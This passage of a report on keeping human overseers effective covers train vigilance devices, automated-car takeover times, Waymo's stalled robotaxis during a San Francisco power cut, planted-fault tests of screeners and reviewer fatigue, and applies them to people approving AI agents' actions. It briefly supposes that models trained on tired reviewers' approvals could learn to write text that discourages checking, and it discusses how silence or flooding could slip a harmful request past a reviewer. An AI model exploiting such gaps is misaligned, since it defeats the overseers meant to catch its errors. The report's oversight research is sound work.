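A second person in the cab can help too. After the crash at Jumperkine, the train company added one between midnight and 6 a.m. But the freight train at Hinton had two people at the front, and investigators suspected that both crew members at Macdona had fallen asleep.

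Cameras come closer to measuring attention because they can track where a person's eyes and head are pointing. Mok's proposed system for trains would detect a sleeping driver in about 2 seconds instead of up to 65, though that figure describes the design rather than its performance in service. False alarms could be a serious problem. If the system made a separate judgement every two seconds, it would make 21,600 in a 12-hour shift, and being wrong about an alert driver only once in 1,000 judgements would still produce about 22 false alarms. A camera also can't show whether someone looking at the track is thinking about it, and its recordings are of little use if supervisors rarely review them, as happened at Uber.

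The most reliable solution is to check the train instead of the driver. Automatic train protection compares the train's speed and position with the signals and applies the brakes if they don't match, whatever the driver is doing. The NTSB concluded that such a system would have prevented the Union Pacific collision, and Foisy described early versions that would have stopped the train at Hinton. This works for signals and speed limits because a computer can determine exactly what the train is allowed to do, but many AI systems escalate cases because there is no rule that exact for the computer to apply.

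### What the devices still achieve

A working vigilance device will stop a train whose driver has left the cab or lost consciousness, provided that there is enough time and nothing else is resetting the device. This is useful, particularly where one person works alone, and the ATSB treats it as the proper use of these devices. It is a mistake to count them as safeguards against fatigue or distraction, as the operator at Jumperkine did when it listed the alerter among its fatigue controls.

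The records these devices keep may be more useful than their alerts. Early in the Jumperkine journey, the driver usually responded while only the light was on. In the last 35 minutes, the driver usually responded after the tone had also started. The Beckwith driver also waited for the tone in the minutes before passing the signal. At Port Hedland, the driver responded to one alert at 3:31 a.m. while only the light was on, then waited for the tone every time after that. A device that detected this change could have called for help well before two of those trains reached a red signal.

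Three incidents are too few to set a threshold, however. Alert drivers may also wait for the tone when they are watching the track or using the radio. A railway would have to check the same kind of records from thousands of uneventful trips to see how often drivers wait for the tone when nothing is wrong, and so how many needless calls a threshold would cause. Railways that already log every press have most of the data they need.

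## Giving people time to respond, and deciding what happens if they do not

An operator who is awake and watching can still respond too late. After a takeover request, a person has to take the controls and work out what is happening, which usually takes longer. Researchers have measured how long each step takes in automated cars, because carmakers need to know how much warning to give a driver who has been reading or playing a game.

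### Why a hand on the wheel proves little

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the request, or from the event that called for one, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, with averages for particular conditions ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, while a hands-free visual task added only 0.29, so much of the delay from holding a device seems to come from putting it down.

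An ordinary owner would probably be slower than this. People responded about a second faster the second time they took over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. Someone who has to take over once a year gets no such practice. The averages also leave out anyone who never responded. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculate a faster average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers on real roads in four manufacturers' cars, but those were probably test drivers who were already watching the road.

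In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath looked at what drivers did after the first movement. They put 60 people in a simulator, and some of them played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The table shows how long it took 90 percent of the most distracted drivers to complete each step.

| Step | Time after the takeover request |
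|---|---|
| Look at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Switch off the automation | 7–8 seconds |
| Check a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

Many drivers were therefore in control of the car for several seconds before they knew what was beside them or how fast they were going, and at 120 km/h a car travels 167 metres in five seconds.

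Some of that delay is normal. People who had been driving by hand also took a while to check their mirrors after the same warning, and the distracted drivers took at most five seconds longer. The distracted drivers braked for hazards just as promptly. The missing awareness probably matters less for an obstacle straight ahead than for a lane change, where the danger may be behind the driver.

In another simulator study, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2016), 79 drivers got their hands back to the wheel equally fast whether or not they had been distracted. But those who had been reading the news or watching a video then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane. The effect was small, and the situations weren't critical. It fits the researchers' explanation that reaching for the wheel is almost a reflex, while understanding the situation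 takes thought.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found that faster takeovers went with harsher braking and swerving and with moderately more crashes. Haste may not have caused the crashes, since an emergency makes drivers hurry and also makes a crash more likely. Either way, a carmaker can't use takeover speed alone to show that its drivers take over safely.

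The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports how many drivers who had been playing a game on a handheld phone put it away when they took back control. At University College London, where turning the wheel or pressing a pedal returned control at once, only 12 percent put the phone away completely. At Loughborough University, where drivers had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, 83 percent put it away. The spoken step may not explain the whole difference, because the sites used different simulators and Loughborough had only 24 drivers. The step would be easy to test, including with people who take over from AI agents, since clicking a "take over" button is no better evidence of readiness than putting a hand on the wheel.

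### How much warning to give

International rules for automated lane keeping give a driver 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request. In all of these studies, the average driver responded much faster, but how often the handover fails depends on the slow drivers.

The London drivers took an average of 4.58 seconds to take control after playing the phone game, with a standard deviation of 3.18. If their times followed a lognormal curve, which has the long tail typical of reaction times, about 6 percent of takeovers would take more than 10 seconds. The curve fits well in the middle, with a median of 3.76 seconds compared with the actual 3.74. P<sub>t</sub>, the nuclear method's term for the chance of running out of time, would then be about 0.06 for taking control within 10 seconds. If the driver also has to check the mirrors and speed first, it would be above 0.1, based on Kuehn and colleagues'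 figures.

More warning helps, but drivers use some of the extra time before taking over. In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, people with longer warnings took 1.35 seconds longer to take over. Some probably used the time well, by checking mirrors or adjusting their seat. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 papers, conclude that takeovers improve as the warning grows longer than the driver needs, but get worse if it is far too long. One reason is that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

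They propose setting the length of the warning for each situation by predicting the driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. This is sensible, but hard to do for the drivers who need it most. In the British study, the slowest takeover took 24.4 seconds, and some people stopped to put the lid back on a pen. No practical warning is long enough for a driver who is asleep. The car therefore needs something safe to do if nobody takes over. In Kuehn's experiment, it stopped itself after 10 seconds without a takeover, and some drivers needed it to.

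### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asked a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. These employees advise the car but don't drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

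According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots. Waymo attributes the surge in requests to the scale of the outage, though it began around sunset and darkness may have made the cars less certain.

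Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams as well as those related to dark traffic lights. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first account of the day, that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections. That is a good record for the day as a whole, but it reveals little about the hour when the replies fell behind.

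According to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, of a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The summary's figure of over 1,500 stalled cars is actually a count of stops. Slow confirmations may not explain all of this. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a deputy fire chief described a car that had encroached on an emergency scene inside an area it was meant to avoid.

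City staff couldn't easily get help from Waymo either. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The city supervisor who led the hearing said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road.

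Waymo told the hearing that it hadn't cancelled trips in progress because its protocol was to get passengers safely to their destinations. It had also relied on the power company's estimates of when the lights would return, which were too optimistic. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. His diagnosis fits the timeline but understates the software's role, because the software determined when the cars requested help and where they waited for it.

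Waymo has since made two main changes. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dark lights surge, so a suspension should follow sooner than the 55 minutes it took before. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there don't need to ask about dark lights. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and acknowledges that they no longer suited a fleet of its current size.

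The second change is stronger because it prevents the requests, but it works only for power cuts. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they have no set response for as the company expands across American cities.

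### How a queue gets out of control

Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how long they waited, so the figures here are invented. Suppose four employees can each answer two requests a minute, or eight in total, and the team normally receives two a minute. They are idle three-quarters of the time, and a manager might well think the team is too big.

Then the lights go out and 20 requests arrive each minute. The backlog is

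B = (a − s) × t

where a is the number of requests that arrive each minute, s is the number that staff can clear and t is the number of minutes since the surge began. It grows by 12 a minute, so 360 requests are waiting after half an hour. If staff answer them in order, a new request takes 360 ÷ 8 = 45 minutes to reach the front. Even if the lights come back on at that moment, the team can reduce the backlog by only six a minute, and needs another hour to clear it.

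In the real queue, a waiting car doesn't send another request, so a backlog of 360 would mean 360 stopped cars, and new requests would slow down as fewer cars were left moving. But stopped cars can block others, which may then ask for help too. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed in pictures from the outage that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

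A manager who looked only at average demand wouldn't have expected this. If cars needed help independently and the whole fleet averaged two requests a minute, a minute with 20 or more requests would come about once in 30 million years. A power cut produces one such minute after another, because every car has the same problem at the same time. The same could happen to a company whose AI agents all use one password when that password expires. Having more agents would make it worse, since they would all ask for help at once.

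Hiring enough people for the worst day can also encourage inattention, because they would have little to do the rest of the time. Keeping up with 20 requests a minute would take ten employees, who would be busy only 10 percent of the time on a normal day. It may be better to train people who do other work and call them in when requests surge, provided they can start within minutes. In this example, six extra people who arrived after half an hour would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't reduce it while the surge lasted.

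Sorting requests by urgency lets staff answer the most urgent ones first. If one request in 20 came from a car that was blocking an ambulance, staff could answer all of those immediately and still have time for seven others each minute. But the system has to recognise the urgent cases, and a car may not detect that it is blocking an ambulance two streets away.

Staff can also answer many requests with one decision. When Waymo marks a region as blacked out, it in effect answers every car that would have asked about a dark traffic light there. This is efficient when the problems are identical, but a wrong answer would reach every car, so the decision deserves more care than a response to one car.

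### What to do when nobody answers

A system that has asked for help needs a default for when no one answers. The best default depends on what happens to the people and things around the system in the meantime.

| Default | Suits a situation where | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and end the task | The stopped state is harmless and can last | Others need the space, or the task is half done |
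| Hold and keep waiting | Answers come quickly and little changes | The queue is long |
| Continue with limits | A slower or narrower version of the task is low-risk | The system has misjudged the situation |
| Undo the last steps | The steps are reversible and nobody has relied on them | Data has leaked or a message has gone out |
| Call a second person | That person is free and easy to reach | The same emergency keeps both people busy |

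Railways design trains to stop when something goes wrong. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so they apply automatically if a hose bursts. A dead-man control uses the same brakes to stop the train if the driver no longer responds. Stopping suits a railway because signals keep other trains away from a stationary one. But a train on fire in a tunnel should usually keep going until it is outside.

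A car has no such protected space. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Parking at the side of the road would qualify, but Smith has long argued that the definition needs a minimum standard, so that a company can't count every stop as safe. In the industry's classification, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 vehicle may depend on a person to do so. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in level 3. On that view, Waymo's remote staff helped keep the cars safe, and the company needed enough of them to do so in an emergency.

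The waiting cars were holding, and holding is only as safe as the wait is short. A few seconds at an intersection do no harm, but after several minutes the car is an obstruction. A designer can work out when to give up by comparing the cost of waiting with the value of the answer. Waiting is worthwhile if

w × T < r × L

where w is the cost of each minute's wait, T is the expected wait in minutes, r is how much the answer lowers the chance of an accident and L is the loss an accident would cause. Suppose that confirmation prevents one crash in 100,000 crossings, that a crash costs $1 million, and that blocking the intersection costs other people $5 a minute. The answer is then worth $10, or two minutes of waiting. With a wait of 45 minutes, which would cost $225, the car should cross carefully by itself or pull over before it reaches the intersection. To apply the rule, the car has to know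 how long the queue is, which the software that manages the requests could tell it.

The same rule would be dangerous for an AI agent requesting permission to delete a database. If a long enough silence counted as permission, anyone who could flood the reviewer with harmless requests could get a harmful one through. An agent should therefore never treat a timeout as approval. It can continue with work that doesn't need permission, such as reading files or preparing a draft, and leave the risky step until someone answers.

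Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, but ends the run if nobody is there to ask. Ending the run works well while the changes exist only in a separate copy of the code, because the user can discard them. It works less well if the agent is halfway through moving customer records from an old database to a new one, since neither may then be complete. A designer can avoid this by having the agent ask before it starts such a step and by making the step reversible until it is finished. Similarly, a car would ask for confirmation while there is still somewhere to pull over.

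Calling a second person works only if that person doesn't depend on the same overloaded system. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed answers on its hotline for emergency services. That made the hotline a poor backup when the city most needed it. The mayor had another way to reach the company, so he got through "pretty immediately", as the city's emergency director put it. Waymo says it now keeps a line of communication open during large events. A ship's bridge alarm that wakes the captain is better than a mayor's phone call because nobody has to know whom to call.

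### When stopping causes the harm

A safe state has to stay safe for as long as help might take to arrive. Over the Fourth of July in 2026, some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). A car with an empty battery can't move aside when somebody finally tells it to. Similarly, if an AI agent's login expired while it waited for approval, it could be unable to finish the job or undo it.

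The number of stopped systems also matters. Drivers can steer around one robotaxi stopped at an intersection, but five can block it completely. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped cars might block the roads that rescuers need. Testing a single car wouldn't reveal this problem, so a company also has to test what happens when a large part of its fleet stops at once.

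Emergencies can make requests more likely to go unanswered and stopping more harmful. Suppose that 1 percent of requests normally go unanswered for too long, and that 1 percent of the cars left waiting block something important. One request in 10,000 then ends badly. If a power cut raises both figures to 20 percent, one in 25 does. An estimate based on ordinary days would be too low by a factor of 400 during the power cut, so a designer should estimate both figures for the same emergency before relying on a stop as the default.

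## Testing operators with planted faults and keeping them practised

Waymo learned how its remote staff coped with a surge of requests when a power cut caused one. An organisation that wants to know sooner has to create the danger itself, because real dangers may come once a year or never. It can do this with a planted fault, an artificial danger inserted into real work. The organisation knows exactly when the danger was present, so it can record whether the operator caught it.

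### Fictional weapons in real bags

Many airports test screeners with threat image projection. Software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the software added the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, since the bag could also hold a real weapon. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a set level.

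Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners saw at one airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these threats with the results of covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79 percent of the items in about 1,200 covert tests, and those with higher scores on fictional items also caught more real ones. But the scores on fictional items were higher overall than the covert test results, so they are more useful for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

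Even comparing people takes a lot of data. In the first half-year, a screener had to see 93 fictional threats before 70 percent of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and not luck. By the last half-year the number had risen to 189, because most scores had bunched near the top. A better standard for scores that affect someone's job is 90 percent, which would have taken 728 threats in the last half-year, more than any screener saw. Two missed faults are therefore too few to justify disciplining a reviewer, because they probably reflect bad luck.

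### How planted faults change the operator

Planting fictional weapons also counteracts the low-prevalence effect, because a screener who sees one every 30 or 40 bags no longer has a job in which dangers almost never appear. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters that rarely appeared among similar shapes. Students found more of these rare targets in the ordinary displays when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target. In one experiment, detection rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent.

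The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for two letters but only one appeared in the extra displays, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the more frequently planted letter and did not examine more of the display, which may explain the result. A company that plants only dangerous deletions may therefore make its reviewers better at noticing deletions but no better at noticing a leaked password.

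Planting faults may also make people readier to say "danger" without making them better at recognising it. Becker and colleagues think their students got better at recognising it, because false alarms did not rise significantly, but a rise would have been hard to detect. If false alarms began at 1 percent, a greater readiness to say "danger" could alone explain the whole improvement to 75.6 percent while raising false alarms only to about 1.8 percent.

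*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared planting targets with adding a second reader, keeping the workload the same. With two readers, both independently read every image, and 4 percent of the images contained a target. With one reader, planted targets raised that share to 44 percent. Planting seemed to produce more hits but also more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in readers' ability to distinguish images with targets from those without. Each experiment had only seven pairs of readers, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Making operators more willing to report a fault is still useful where a needless refusal does little harm.

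*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier studies in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets if they got feedback on every decision. Such feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Telling reviewers which planted faults they caught or missed is probably better than confirming every correct approval.

The improvement from planted faults may fade soon after the planting stops. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that screeners who had just worked through a set full of banned objects remained better at spotting them when they became rare again. But according to Chen and Howe, this effect wears off over a few dozen images. If an organisation plants faults only during a six-week audit, the results may not reflect how its operators perform afterwards.

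### When operators recognise the test

Some of the fictional weapons projected into X-ray images of baggage look fake. A bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle among neatly aligned items in a tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 professional screeners 600 such images. An odd angle, which affected about one image in six, made screeners 6.5 percentage points more likely to catch the weapon. The distortion was small, since the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7 percent without those images.

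Familiarity with the test images could distort the scores more. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, average scores rose over the four years, but the data can't show whether screeners became more skilled or just learned to recognise the pictures. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images, which showed each item from four angles, and it replaced at least 10 percent of the images a year. The average screener saw 345 fictional threats every six months, so someone who stayed for all four years would have seen each item about four times.

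Reviewers might recognise a planted command in an AI agent's approval prompt by an unfamiliar folder name, or because nothing the agent did earlier explains it. They might also hear about it from other reviewers. An organisation can check for this by mixing new faults with reused ones and comparing how often reviewers catch each kind. If they catch 95 percent of the reused faults and 70 percent of the new ones, 70 percent is the better estimate of their detection rate.

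Operators can also start to assume that every danger is a test. Suppose 2.9 percent of bags contain a fictional weapon, as at Buser's airport, and one in a million contains a real one (an invented figure). When a screener sees a weapon, the odds are 29,000 to 1 that it is fictional. At an airport this does little harm, because the screener presses the same button either way. In a control room, people might wait to see whether the alarm was a drill. The system should therefore reveal a planted fault only after the operator has responded as they would to a real one. The fault must also be harmless if the operator misses it. Anthropic achieved this in its August test by changing only the text on the screen.

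### How many planted faults a claim needs

If an operator catches every planted fault, the number needed to support a claim is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where R is the share of dangers the operator is claimed to catch and C is the confidence in the claim. Jose (2023) calls this the success run theorem. The reasoning is that someone who catches exactly 90 percent of faults would catch 29 in a row only 4.7 percent of the time, so a clean run of 29 is good evidence of a rate above 90 percent.

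| Claim, with 95% confidence | Planted faults, with no miss | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% caught | 29 | Nearly 7 months |
| At least 95% caught | 59 | Nearly 14 months |
| At least 99% caught | 299 | Nearly 6 years |

NASA holds people who inspect critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft to the 90 percent standard. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes one accepted test, which uses at least 29 specimens with artificial flaws of a chosen size. Inspectors must also examine flawless metal, because someone could find every flaw by reporting one in every piece. A test of people who review AI needs to count false alarms for the same reason.

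An operator can miss one or two faults and still pass if the test is longer. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of an aircraft engineering handbook, shows that catching 45 out of 46 faults, or 59 out of 61, also supports the 90 percent claim. (The 95 percent claim needs 59 out of 59.) But the organisation should choose the number of faults in advance. If it extends the test to 46 faults after one miss and to 61 after a second, an operator who catches exactly 90 percent of faults on average will pass about 9 percent of the time instead of 4.7 percent.

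The test also fails many good operators. Someone who catches 97.6 percent of faults has only an even chance of catching the 29 in a row needed to pass, so failing does not show that an operator is below 90 percent. Passing also reveals little about dangers that are harder to spot, so AFGROW recommends planting cracks of many sizes and fitting a curve of detection against size, which NASA says takes 40 to 60 flaws. The equivalent for AI agents would be to vary how obvious the danger is.

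With one planted fault a week, the operator's performance may change before the test ends. Catching every fault for 29 weeks is evidence of average performance over the whole period, including the early weeks when the job was new. The last seven weeks alone would only support a claim that the operator catches at least 65 percent of faults.

Faster testing also has drawbacks. At the airport's rate of 2.9 percent, a reviewer who handles 1,000 cases a week would meet 29 planted faults in that time, but the test would measure how well they perform when they expect a danger in every 34 cases. Testing ten operators together at one fault a week each would take three weeks, but it would measure the group rather than each operator. If nine of them catch everything and the tenth catches half, the group still has a one-in-eight chance of catching all 30 faults, and the tenth operator would then go on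 missing half of the dangers on their shifts.

### Breaks and rotation

European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a break or move to another task. The limit does not come from research on baggage screening. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found that performance did not fall among screeners who worked through an hour-long simulation without a break. Ten-minute breaks did not affect performance, though screeners who took them reported less distress.

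In a later field study, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 screeners worked for up to an hour while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The first group's hit rate held steady when the workload was low or average, but under a high workload they sped up over time and missed more. Data from another airport showed the same pattern. When screeners there handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94 percent to 87 percent after half an hour.

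The field study probably makes long sessions look safer than they are, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and the average session lasted only 35 minutes. They also saw fictional weapons throughout, unlike someone who watches an AI system that almost never fails. Even so, the study suggests that limiting prompts per hour may protect a busy reviewer better than a fixed break. Neither measure addresses complacency, because the machine still seems to need no checking even when the operator is rested.

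### Returning work to the operator

In a flight simulation published in 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested whether a short spell of manual work makes people better monitors. As in the 1993 experiment, automation watched the gauges while participants did other work. Everyone detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then took over the gauges for ten minutes before the automation resumed. They caught significantly more failures in the remaining 40 minutes than people whose gauges stayed automated. The benefit was similar whether everyone in a group got the manual spell or only those who had been monitoring poorly.

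This is the best evidence for adaptive automation, and it required people to do the task by hand for only ten minutes in ninety. But the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts for a day or a month. The method also works only for tasks that a person can still do, such as writing one of an agent's code changes, and not for sorting a million transactions an hour. Each handover also carries some risk, so the system should hand over the task at a quiet moment.

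Another approach is to let people see the software fail during training. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Some had seen the software give wrong diagnoses in training, while others had only been told that it could. Those who had seen failures checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was small and measured behaviour soon after training. A few convincing failures are easy to add to a course, but an organisation would have to repeat them, since operators who then see months of correct answers learn to trust the software again.

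Neither method preserves operators' full ability to do the job without automation. That requires longer practice. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator sessions where that was impossible. The equivalent for AI systems is a drill in which staff work for several hours with the AI switched off. Detection fell among colonoscopists working without AI, which is a reason to try such drills, but there is little direct evidence that they keep overseers skilled.

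A drill can show how long staff take to get the work under control, how many errors they make compared with before the AI arrived, and which employees have never done the job unaided. Staff can prepare for an announced drill, so a surprise drill is more realistic. It is also more dangerous, so the AI should stay ready to resume the work.

### Changing the warnings or adding a reviewer

There is good evidence that varying the appearance of warnings reduces habituation. In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, it prevented much of the decline over three weeks. The change is easy to make, but it is unlikely to help a reviewer who ignores warnings because most of them are wrong. Three weeks is also too short to show whether people eventually get used to the variation.

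A second reviewer is much more expensive, and the results are mixed. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues cite one later study in which a second reader did reduce the effect of rarity. In a simulated cockpit, Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong advice.

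Adding a second reviewer can help less than expected because the same cases fool both people and because each may leave the careful check to the other. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80 percent of dangers, but each of two reviewers relaxes and catches only 60 percent. If their misses were independent, the pair would still catch 84 percent. If the second caught only 40 percent of what the first missed, the pair would catch 76 percent, less than one reviewer who felt solely responsible.

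How reviewers work together matters as well as how many there are. At a breast screening service in Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each image and a third decides when they disagree. An organisation that uses two reviewers for AI actions can similarly hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, or it can give them different things to check. It should test the pair with planted faults, as well as each person, because only the pair's result shows how much the second reviewer adds.

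### Supports proposed for overseers of AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues grouped supports like these into six categories, drawing mostly on research about older kinds of automation. They report no tests of their own. Other researchers have tested a few of these supports on people who oversee AI agents.

| Category | Examples | Tests on overseers of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's; answering a question about the evidence; confirming a risky step | Approval prompts only. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. |
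| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone; reviewing actions in batches; automated checks; clearer displays | Limits that users wrote stopped fewer oversteps than asking every time (Yan). Clearer prompts cut approval of unsafe requests from 55% to 24% (Hossain and colleagues). No known test of batches. |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planted faults; tracking review time, refusals and requests for evidence; audits | Anthropic planted faults to measure people. No known test of whether acting on the results helps. |
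| Training and exercises | Working without AI; learning to judge AI output and notice one's own fatigue | None known |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | None known |
| Role design | Expert overseers who gain nothing from approving; no output targets | None known |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that some of these supports, including breaks, rotation, planted faults and audits, keep working when the overseer's judgement declines, because they don't depend on it. This is a sensible reason to adopt them first, although a break can't restore a lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting a missed fault trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence about a person, but it's enough to justify a break, which does little harm if the miss was bad luck.

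Among their new proposals, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. Developers may use approvals to train later models, and a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly. The models could then learn to produce text that discourages checking. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements of it.

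### Signs of decay in the logs

Between planted faults, ordinary records can show signs that reviewers are paying less attention. Several of the signs below come from the same inventory, and each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter but approvals stay the same | The reviewer has become quicker with practice | Plant a fault that only a full reading would reveal |
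| Complex cases take no longer than simple ones | A new display summarises complex cases well | Ask the reviewer to explain a recent complex approval |
| Refusals become rarer | The agent now makes fewer bad proposals | Have someone else judge a sample of approvals without seeing the first decision |
| Reviewers stop asking for more information | The prompt now includes what they used to look up | Remove a necessary detail from a planted case |
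| Nobody uses the stop button or calls the expert on duty | Nothing has required it, or people ask a colleague in person | Plant a case that requires it, and time the answer |

Small counts can also be misleading. A reviewer who sees 200 prompts a week and refuses 3 percent of them will refuse six in an average week. By chance, that count will fall to two or fewer in about one week in 16. In a team of 20, at least one reviewer will show such a drop in most weeks.

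Reviewers who know that managers track review time can leave each prompt open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. When a log looks suspicious, planting a fault is a better response than disciplining the reviewer, because it tests what the reviewer catches, which the log doesn't show.

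## Deciding how much reliability to claim for a human response

An organisation that has tested its reviewers with planted faults still has to decide how much reliability to claim for them in its safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to run. Companies that run chemical plants and nuclear power stations have had to make this decision about their operators for decades, and they claim much less reliability for a person than the makers of many AI products do.

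### One failure in ten

Process plants commonly use layer-of-protection analysis, which works with rough figures, often to the nearest power of ten. The analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong and multiplies that by the chance that each safeguard fails:

f = f<sub>0</sub> × PFD<sub>1</sub> × PFD<sub>2</sub> × …

Here f is how often harm occurs, f<sub>0</sub> is how often the initial fault occurs, and each PFD is one safeguard's probability of failure on demand. (A full analysis also allows for conditions such as whether anything ignites the fuel, and adds up all the possible causes.)

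The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), British guidance written after the Buncefield fuel depot explosion, gives the example of a weekly task that a person gets wrong one time in 100, or about once every two years. Suppose the mistake would overfill a petrol tank if nothing stopped the flow. If a colleague who hears the alarm fails to stop it one time in ten, the tank will overflow about once in 19 years. Adding an automatic shut-off that fails one time in 100 would extend that to about 1,900 years.

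The guidance allows a PFD no lower than 0.1 for an ordinary alarm and the response to it, citing the process industry's safety standard, BS EN 61511. That figure covers the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve together, so the operator alone has to do better than nine in ten. To claim even this much, a site should be able to show that:

- the alarm, the operator's action and the equipment it uses are independent of the original fault and of the other safeguards;
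- the alarm has high priority, clearly indicates the hazard and stands out from other alarms;
- written instructions give the correct response, and operators have practised it well;
- somebody is always there to respond;
- there is enough time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out, even for an inexperienced operator.

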